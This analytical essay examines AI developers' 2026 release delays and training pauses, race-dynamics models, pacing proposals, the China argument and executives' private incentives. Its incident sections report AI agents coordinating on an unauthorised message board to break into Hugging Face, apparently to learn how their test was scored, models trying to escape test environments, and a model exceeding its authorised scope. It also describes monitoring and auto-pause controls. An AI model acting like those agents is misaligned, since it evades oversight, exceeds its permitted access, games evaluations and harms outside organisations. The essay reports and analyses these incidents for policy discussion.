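In March 2026, Fortune (2026) described a leaked draft announcement in which Anthropic warned that Claude Mythos signalled a coming wave of AI systems able to exploit software flaws far faster than defenders could respond. The company planned to give early access to organisations that could use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own code. In April, Mythos became the first model that Anthropic publicly judged too risky for general release, according to *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026).

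Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company first had models of this class in February. Only a small group of cyber-defence partners could use them until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If the lead was only a few months, the four-month delay could have used up most of it.

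Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so the company's most expensive completed delay, that of Mythos, was a judgement by its executives. A few days before the announcement, Anthropic had added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it might pause development or deployment even where no commitment required it. The delay shows that executives can be more cautious than their own rules require. They could also have released Mythos in February without breaking those rules.

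Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, says that an unauthorised group got access to the model on the day of the announcement, despite the restriction. By October, Anthropic itself was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Defenders therefore had a head start of about six months, which is enough to repair a lot of software if they use it well.

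Holding a model back is also easier than withdrawing it later, when businesses will have built products that depend on it. Anthropic warned in its stock market filing that it might discover a model's new abilities only after deployment and then have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

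### The Hugging Face break-in

Two of OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI was running many copies of the models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

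Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. That delay reflects worse on OpenAI's monitoring than the break-in itself does, because the test was meant to bring out dangerous behaviour.

OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It also introduced monitoring tools that should alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the work automatically if the teams can't resolve the alert in that time, as Fortune (2026) reported in September.

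Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations during badly configured tests, and the company paused some riskier training for several weeks. It now has a system that stops a task if the model appears to be trying to escape or exploit its test environment. It has also moved about 150 product engineers to security work and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default.

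The new controls didn't prevent the network breach on September 20, after which OpenAI paused its most advanced training again. The second incident did far less damage than the first, and OpenAI itself detected it. This is some evidence that its monitoring had improved, though one case isn't enough to tell by how much.

### GPT-6 Astra and its successor

In August, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattacks. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra had. Two days later, it started giving a limited set of organisations access, and it expected to include paying ChatGPT users within days. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Most customers therefore waited only briefly for the model, and only its advanced cyber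 abilities stayed restricted. This approach burdens a developer much less than Anthropic's four-month wait, but it depends on filters that can separate a dangerous request from an ordinary programming question.

In late September, OpenAI shelved its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found that the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. About a month later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra.

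### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic's latest delay affects a model it had not yet begun to train. On November 30, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. No incident prompted the delay, and he said the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

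Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and to set up restricted computing clusters that should make its model weights harder to steal. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A developer can't undo the theft of its weights, so there is a good case for finishing this work before training begins.

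Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. But the delay sets Anthropic back the full six weeks only if everything else would have been ready in November. Anthropic can also keep improving its existing models through reinforcement learning in the meantime, so the company as a whole may not fall six weeks behind.

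Anthropic is holding back some newer models from general release because its safeguards against misuse aren't strong enough, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. But Scripps News reports that the company has continued to update its top Mythos and Fable models, and released new versions of both on November 9.

The company is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt. If the new model would speed up research by 10% compared with the old one, which staff can still use, the company loses 1.4 days of progress by waiting, and if it would double the speed, the company loses 14 days. The rule therefore slows the company little in ordinary times and most when a new model would suddenly make research much faster, which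 is when a delay is most useful. However, two weeks may be too short to understand such a model, and Amodei wants a law that would require 60 to 90 days.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is a gamble with fixed odds, arguing that developers can change the odds by what they do. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build it safely, or how he would find out that he was wrong. The promise to stop would mean more if Anthropic described what evidence would make it stop.

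### Models with no published tests

Developers that explain their caution get public attention, but others say much less. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025, only twelve companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

Developers that have a framework don't always publish test results either. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety document about three weeks later. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 with no published safety evaluation, within days of an update that had led its chatbot to post antisemitic messages and call itself "MechaHitler". xAI published a report on the model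 six weeks later.

The companies may have tested carefully in each case. But outsiders can't use a report published weeks after launch to question the decision, and if the model had open weights, even the developer could no longer act on the report.

### Rules, judgement and incidents

| Decision | Trigger | Length or cost | What followed | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 withheld, 2019 | Fear of mass-produced false text | Nine months | Full release | Judgement |
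| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Possible help with biological weapons | Stronger protections | Released with them | Rule, as a precaution |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Possible help with biological weapons | Stronger protections | Released with them | Rule, as a precaution |
| OpenAI's open-weights model, July 2025 | Need for more safety tests | About three weeks | Weights published | Judgement |
| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Skill at exploiting software flaws | Four months | General release in June | Judgement |
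| OpenAI's training pause, August 2026 | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Training resumed | Incident |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical cyber threshold | Brief limit on users, lasting limit on cyber abilities | Wider release | Rule |
| OpenAI's second pause, September 2026 | Breach of network isolation | September 20 to October 1 | Training resumed | Incident |
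| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Model exceeded its authorised scope | Loss of the planned October release | GPT-6.1 Terra released | Judgement and quality control |
| Anthropic's pretraining, November 2026 | Higher safety standard | At least six weeks | May be extended | Judgement |
| Anthropic's hold on some new models, November 2026 | Weak safeguards against misuse | No fixed end | Older models still updated | Judgement |

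Rules set beforehand explain only three of these eleven decisions and none of the longest delays. They mostly determined how a developer released a model, by requiring filters or restricted access, and had much less effect on whether it released the model. Executives still had to use their judgement, because in 2025 neither Anthropic nor OpenAI knew whether its model had crossed the threshold.

This doesn't prove that the rules are weak. A developer that knows a threshold is coming can build the safeguards in advance and avoid any delay, in which case the rule has worked even though outsiders can't see its effect. Outsiders could better judge whether a rule is weak if a model crossed a threshold before its safeguards were ready. Mythos was close to such a case, and Anthropic did wait, but its policy had no threshold for the danger in question.

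The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra overlaps with ordinary quality control. OpenAI might well have acted the same way if the worst possible result were an angry customer, since few businesses want an agent that goes beyond its instructions. OpenAI also had legal reasons to stop training models that break into other firms' computers. But a paying customer would not see Mythos's hacking skill as a defect, so the Mythos decision is better evidence that a developer will give up revenue to prevent harm to other people.

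So far, developers' judgement has led them to be more cautious than the rules required, but it is less reliable than rules. It depends on who is in charge and how much money they can afford to lose, and it sets no standard for the next decision. The pauses after incidents are weaker evidence of caution, because each developer stopped after its models had already broken out. They do show that a company can halt its most important training within days.

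### What outsiders can't check

Most of what the public knows about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. The Tech Trenches post asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the pretraining delay happened, since outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training begins. The post also gives the best reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in its October 26 filing that it had postponed pretraining for more than a month to better protect its weights, and a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. A delay therefore probably took place, but nobody can check whether training would otherwise have begun in November.

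Amodei's estimate of what the Mythos delay cost is just as hard to verify. The leaked draft is a little more useful, because it shows that Anthropic had planned to give the model to defenders first even before there was any public reaction. But the company wrote the draft for publication, so it reveals little about the private discussion.

Outside evaluators have begun to fill some of the gaps. METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its employees between August 12 and October 29. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that around 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz concludes that developers are giving evaluators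 some access, but not the full employee-like access the developers promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

METR's estimate is also very close to the doubling of AI progress in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, but the two aren't the same. The threshold concerns overall capabilities, and Anthropic measures the doubling against its fastest sustained progress without much help from AI. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and the two figures are close enough that its decision could depend on interpretation. If it concluded that a model had crossed it, a heavily redacted Risk Report on that model would need an outside review.

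The policy also provides for a yearly third-party check on whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The reviewer can establish that the chief executive and the RSO signed a report and sent it to the board, but not whether they were right to approve it. Because risk assessments are mostly free-form, Mowshowitz doubts that a law could specify them in a way that is hard for an unwilling company to game.

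The public record is also incomplete in a way that makes developers look careful. Companies announce the models they delay, but have little reason to announce that a safety team objected to a release and was overruled. They may also abandon dangerous models without saying so, in which case the record would make them look less careful than they are. Outsiders cannot judge how well these procedures work without a list of every model that came up for approval, what the advisers recommended and what the executives decided, and no developer publishes such a list.

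## The argument that others will deploy anyway

An executive who wants to release a risky model can point to the competition. If this company holds back, a rival will soon release something similar with weaker safeguards, so holding back achieves nothing. A more careful version of this argument underlies Anthropic's current policy:

- Total risk depends on what every developer does.
- Rivals will go ahead even if one careful company stops.
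- A careful company at the frontier lowers the total risk, through its safety research and its influence on others.
- So if that company stops alone, the world may become more dangerous.

The argument relies on the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what other available systems already pose.

### Whether one company's restraint matters

How much a rival's model matters depends on the type of harm. Suppose five companies sell models that could help terrorists make a pathogen, and the terrorists use whichever has the weakest filters. The yearly risk of a pandemic is 1% if at least one such model is available and zero if none is. If the filters are all equally weak, each company can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model wouldn't reduce the risk. Accepting this argument would excuse all five, even though together they are responsible for the whole 1%. The first company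 to release such a model couldn't have made this argument, because its release raised the risk from zero to 1%.

The risks of accidents at different companies mostly add up. If five companies each run a model with a 1% yearly chance of escaping and causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 5% a year, and any company that stops removes about a fifth of it. The argument that others will deploy anyway is therefore much weaker for the risk of losing control of a model than for the risk of misuse.

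The argument is also weaker when the rival is only expected to release its model and hasn't yet done so. In the pandemic example, a company that releases six months before anyone else adds half a year of risk, or 0.5%. Anthropic had models like Claude Mythos for months before China's GLM-5.3 nearly matched them. For most of that time, Anthropic couldn't have said that equivalent help was available elsewhere.

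Rivals do feel pressure to go ahead. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement saying that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. But companies sometimes resist it. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models broke into other organisations, and OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In January, thezvi's *On The Adolescence of Technology* criticised Amodei for saying flatly that others would go ahead regardless. By September, Amodei was asking the others to slow down, a request that makes sense only if they might do so.

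The more rivals there are, the less likely it is that all of them will hold back. If each has an independent 80% chance of holding back when asked, the chance that all of them do is 64% with two rivals and 11% with ten.

The claim that a careful company lowers the total risk is harder to check. Suppose its rivals alone would pose a 10% risk of catastrophe. The company adds 2 percentage points, but its research and example reduce the rivals' risk to 7%, for a total of 9%. But if the extra competition also makes the rivals hurry, their risk might fall only to 9%. The total would then be 11%, and the world would be safer without the company. Nobody can measure these effects precisely enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

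### Anthropic's promise to pause

Before February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its models at an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. If it couldn't provide adequate safeguards, it would have to stop. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped that promise. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

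When it announced the change, Anthropic also gave more practical reasons. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. The political climate had turned against regulation. Some of the strongest safeguards seemed impossible for a single company, and a report by the research organisation RAND described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

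These are good reasons for wanting collective action, but they don't all support dropping the promise. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to stop if it couldn't build the required safeguards, and the promise mattered most in the situation that led Anthropic to drop it. Anthropic still deserves some credit for refusing to keep the promise in name only, which it could have done by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it could easily meet them. Changing a promise before it applies is also more honest than breaking it afterwards.

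The current policy still limits how Anthropic can use the argument about rivals. The company must say when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal contribution is small. If it considers the industry-wide risk high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must also compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the trust must also approve the report.

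An appendix contains three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, with clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
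| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Delay as needed to match or exceed the competitors' overall risk reduction |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

No row in the appendix requires a delay when Anthropic is level with a careless rival, which is the case that worries people most. The commitments also apply only when Anthropic has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it often won't have enough information. It therefore has fewer obligations when it knows less about its rivals. Anthropic can still choose to pause, as it did when it delayed its next pretraining run, but the appendix would not have required that delay.

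### OpenAI's clause and the rising baseline

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has a similar clause. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that danger. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

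This is stricter than letting a company act on a guess about what rivals will do. But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, each of which raises the total risk by no more than 10%. The risk can reach 2.6 times its original level after 10 releases and almost 11 times after 25. No single decision looks reckless, because each company can truthfully say that most of the risk existed before its release.

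OpenAI's promise to stay safer than its rival helps only a little, because it ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful developer. If the rival's filters fail half the time, OpenAI could keep its promise with filters that fail 49% of the time. The condition about overall risk should prevent such a large drop, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition. A fixed baseline for all companies, such as the risk at the start of 2026, would be better, because every release would then use up part of the same allowance.

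### Two models of a race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some ability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its ability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, losing to the rival is as bad as a disaster. With two teams that know each other's abilities, and a leader ahead by Δ, the leader will choose

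s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any safer, the other team could win by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth almost s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The other team is tempted whenever s is above Δ/e, so the leader can't afford to be safer than that.

If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. It falls to 50% if enmity is 0.4 and to zero if enmity is 0.2. Leaders who describe a rival's victory as intolerable may therefore make the race more dangerous, even if their own team wins.

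More information can also increase the risk in this model. Suppose abilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and e is 1. If neither team knows even its own ability, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. If both teams know both abilities, the average risk is about 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind chooses a safety level near 0.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two players who must each decide whether to deploy artificial general intelligence first. The winner gets a prize worth V and pays a cost I. The AI is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, both players suffer a catastrophe of size D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

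Deploy first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Let the rival deploy: −(1 − π)D

The possible catastrophe lowers both payoffs equally, so it cancels out when a player compares them. A player will deploy first whenever the prize V is above I/π, but deploying has a positive expected value only when V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. A larger catastrophe widens this region because it raises the second threshold but not the first.

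With illustrative figures of 90% for π and 9 for I, the thresholds are as follows.

| Size of catastrophe (D) | Prize at which a player deploys | Prize that justifies the risk to that player | Prize that justifies the risk to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 121 | 232 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1,121 | 2,232 |

Suppose the prize is a gain of 100 and a catastrophe is a loss of 1,000. Deploying first then has an expected value of −19, while letting the rival deploy has an expected value of −100. Each player therefore deploys, though both would be better off if neither did.

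This result depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the other player doesn't. Tan assumes that the race is already under way, so the model doesn't show that rivals will go ahead regardless. Suppose holding back gives some chance that the rival also holds back, leaving both players with a payoff of zero. With a catastrophe of 1,000, holding back is better if that chance is above 81%. With a catastrophe of 10,000, the threshold falls to 8.1%. So if a rival might respond to restraint, a larger catastrophe is a stronger reason to wait. Tan cites a similar result from a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players can still choose whether to race. Mutual restraint is stable in that model if the loss from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first.

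Tan also considers a player who thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it puts its own chance of success at 90% and the rival's at 80%, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, deploying first seems to reduce its expected loss by 100 units, whatever the prize. It would therefore deploy even a worthless AI to stop the rival from going first. If the player is right, deploying first does lower the risk. But both players may believe their own AI is safer, in which case at least one is wrong, and both become more eager to deploy first the more they fear the catastrophe.

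Tan also makes the extreme assumption that the loser gets almost nothing, whereas AI companies that come second still have customers and revenue. Sharing the prize removes much of the pressure, but with the catastrophe set at 1,000, the loser would need about 48% of the prize before the players waited as long as society would want. Tan also predicts that a limited disaster wouldn't slow the race. The Hugging Face break-in two months after the May 2026 draft is some evidence against this, since OpenAI paused in response and Amodei cited it as a reason for the whole industry to slow down. But the pauses were short, and the race continued.

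### Racing to the top

Amodei's answer to competitive pressure is a "race to the top", in which a company shows that responsible practices are possible and gets rivals to copy them. He says he asks new employees who joined Anthropic because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first safety policy in 2023, and some companies later added similar filters for dangerous biology. But most of the practices that have spread let a company keep releasing models. If Anthropic's example alone could get rivals to promise to pause, it would have had less reason to drop its own promise.

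Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that its best practices are still woefully inadequate. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. That seems a good reason for Anthropic to give up some of its lead. But a company far behind would have less influence and find it harder to study the most dangerous models.

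### Limits that rivals agree on

An agreement could remove the fear that others will go ahead. The signatories of the July statement asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development. They did not call for an immediate pause, and they disagreed about what should come next. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, preferred that the companies design the arrangements voluntarily before the government stepped in.

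In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. They can learn far more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

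On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies agree not to let their models go below a certain perplexity until they reach a stated safety milestone, which might be a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower value means better prediction. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities as models reach a log perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. If he is using natural logarithms, a model in that range is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely continuations.

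Altman endorsed the idea, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. But Pachocki did not say what the first limit would be or when the limits would start, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

Comparing perplexity between companies is also difficult. Models predict text in pieces called tokens, and in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,000 units. Log-perplexity is this error divided by the number of tokens, so it is 0.77 for a model that divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and 0.63 for one that uses 1,600. The second model would appear to have passed the limit although it predicts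 no better.

The companies could fix this by measuring error per character on the same text. A harder problem is that perplexity mainly reflects pretraining, while reinforcement learning can give a model dangerous new abilities without improving its prediction of ordinary text. Pachocki allows for other measurements, and any workable limit would probably need them.

Competition law is another obstacle. An agreement between rivals to slow development can look like an agreement to restrict output or innovation, which the US Sherman Act may prohibit. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing exemptions give only partial protection, so companies may need the government's involvement or a new legal exemption. A company can still slow down on its own, but companies that want anything like Pachocki's common limit may have to resolve the legal questions before the technical ones.

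### A pause and the China argument

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the United States should go further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) says a pause would buy time and show China that the US is serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

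The group has also estimated the effects of milder measures. A 60-to-90-day wait before companies use a new model for AI research would delay the full automation of that research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. If a company followed Anthropic's experimental 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two and four weeks respectively. Moving one pretraining run back by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. These figures are medians from the group's uncertain forecasts, but they suggest that small, isolated delays achieve little.

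Lifland and Amodei mainly disagree about how much time safety requires. If one or two years are enough, the US might be able to slow down while keeping some of its lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in January he described China as the country most likely to overtake the US in AI and called its government autocratic, with a high-tech surveillance state. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead, and says they already have a substantial advantage in computing power.

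This concern is serious because a government with much better AI than its opponents might make its rule permanent, which would also be an irreversible harm. But how much risk the concern justifies depends on how bad a Chinese lead would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that slowing down lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raises the chance that China gets ahead by 20. Slowing down is then better unless a Chinese lead would be more than a quarter as bad as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe were extinction, someone who expects a Chinese lead to bring a harsh but temporary dictatorship would probably slow down, while someone who expects permanent worldwide tyranny might not.

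The China argument also has little bearing on most decisions by a single company. If Anthropic delays a model while OpenAI continues, the US keeps its lead. Even if every American company delayed public release, they would still have the models and could study them internally. Holding back Mythos, for example, didn't give Chinese developers access to it. The argument is much stronger against a long halt to all American development.

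Mowshowitz thinks the US has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if American companies stopped. A US pause would slow Chinese developers too if they mostly follow American advances, but they could use it to move ahead if they can make the same advances independently. How quickly they catch up doesn't show whether they could lead, because following is usually easier.

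Neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed eager to slow down in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump responded to Amodei's proposal by saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Amodei wants the US to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports, which gives Chinese officials an obvious reason to be suspicious. But the two countries agreed that month to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This is far less than a pause, though it could help each side learn whether the other is willing to act.

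Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei also opposes a pause because AI offers great benefits and because he thinks developers can build it safely. If he would refuse even a worldwide pause for those reasons, they alone must justify the risk, since rivals would have paused too.

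## The private interests of those who decide

Even if every rival paused, the people in charge of an AI company might accept a risk that most others would refuse. They get far more of the money and credit than anyone else if a release succeeds, but if it kills everyone, each of them loses one life, like everyone else. The gamble can therefore be rational for them and bad for almost everybody else, even if nobody lies or miscalculates.

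The earlier scale values life at average US consumption at 6 units and assumes logarithmic utility. On this scale, someone whose consumption would double breaks even at about a 10% risk of death. Someone whose consumption would rise a thousandfold would gain 6.9 units and breaks even at 53.5%. At a 30% risk, the gamble lowers the expected value of life from 6 to 4.7 for the first person and raises it to 9 for the second.

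### What the very rich still have to gain

In this example, the decider starts with an average income, which is unrealistic. People who run leading AI companies are usually rich already, so extra money adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. The table shows how much this matters for the two values of relative risk aversion (γ) used in the earlier examples.

| Change in consumption | Break-even risk, γ = 1 | Break-even risk, γ = 2 |
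|---|---|---|
| From the average to twice the average | 10% | 8% |
| From the average to 1,000 times the average | 53.5% | 14% |
| From 1,000 to 2,000 times the average | 5% | about 1 in 14,000 |
| From 1,000 to a million times the average | 35% | about 1 in 7,000 |

Anthropic's founders belong in the lower half of the table. Each of the seven sold about $280 million of shares when the company went public in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B*. At average US consumption of about $40,000 a year, $280 million would last 7,000 years. Each founder also kept shares worth around $25 billion at the November 30 price. If γ is 2, no amount of extra spending money could justify a founder taking more than about a 1-in-7,000 risk of death. Greed for spending money is therefore a poor explanation of what the founders do. It better explains what junior employees do,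 because someone with ordinary savings and shares they can't yet sell is still near the top of the table.

Charitable motives weaken more slowly as wealth grows. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price, although the company's stock market filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable. A founder who keeps the promise gives up most of the personal gain. But the second billion dollars spent on vaccines may save nearly as many lives as the first, so a sincere philanthropist could care more about the share price than a selfish billionaire would.

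Status is another motive. The credit for building superintelligence first can matter enormously to the winning team, but it adds little to the benefit for society, because most of that credit would otherwise have gone to the runner-up.

A sense of mission can have a similar effect. People who believe their company is the safest will count its commercial success as a benefit to the world. According to Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. When a decision serves both the mission and the business plan, even the executives may not know which was their reason for making it.

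Everyone could share the hope of a longer life, so it is less of a private interest than money or fame. But its value depends on age. Suppose success would add 100 years to everyone's life. In expected years of life, someone with 30 years left would break even at a 77% risk of death, and someone with 70 years left at 59%. The older person is also more likely to die during a delay. A 60-year-old executive who honestly weighs their own survival may therefore be more impatient than a student would want.

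### When a company can't pay for the damage

Liability law can make a company take account of harm to other people by forcing it to pay for that harm, but only up to the value of what the company owns. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose their investment, but victims can't claim the shareholders' houses or savings.

Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, and its flotation raised about $79 billion more for the company. If nobody else had a claim on this money, it could cover damages for about 21,000 deaths at $10 million each, over 400 times the damages for a disaster at California's threshold of 50 deaths. But damages for a pandemic with 5 million deaths would be $50 trillion, and the company could pay about 0.4% of that. Liability can therefore deter the smaller disasters covered by California's law much better than the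 ones Anthropic calls catastrophic.

Suppose a release would add $20 billion to the value of a $1.3 trillion company and give its customers $80 billion in benefits, but might cause that pandemic.

| Whose interests count | Gain | Greatest loss | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders, with limited liability | $20 billion | $1.3 trillion | 1.5% |
| Society | $100 billion | $50 trillion | 0.2% |
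| A company that somehow had to pay for everything | $20 billion | $50 trillion | 0.04% |

At a 1% risk, the shareholders expect to gain about $7 billion while society expects to lose about $400 billion. Shareholders who own a small stake in every large company should be more cautious, since a pandemic would also hurt their other investments. At Anthropic, they can't insist on caution because the founders can outvote them.

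Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," could cover, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a correction in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No court can make a company pay after human extinction, and few could collect much after a disaster that bankrupts it. Weil would therefore have courts act earlier, when a smaller accident shows that a developer took such risks. The developer would pay for the actual damage, plus punitive damages for the worse outcome that might have happened.

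Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing the $50 trillion pandemic. The expected cost of the pandemic is $50 million. If a court adds $5 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident occurs, the developer's expected punitive damages are also $50 million. This gives the developer the right incentive before the release, even though it will never pay for a pandemic.

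Weil would also require developers to carry insurance and make them strictly liable for some harms, so victims wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Amodei's position is milder. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he favors keeping existing liability law alongside new regulation and holding companies responsible when they fail to take reasonable care. Under that standard, victims of a disaster would get nothing from a developer that had taken reasonable care.

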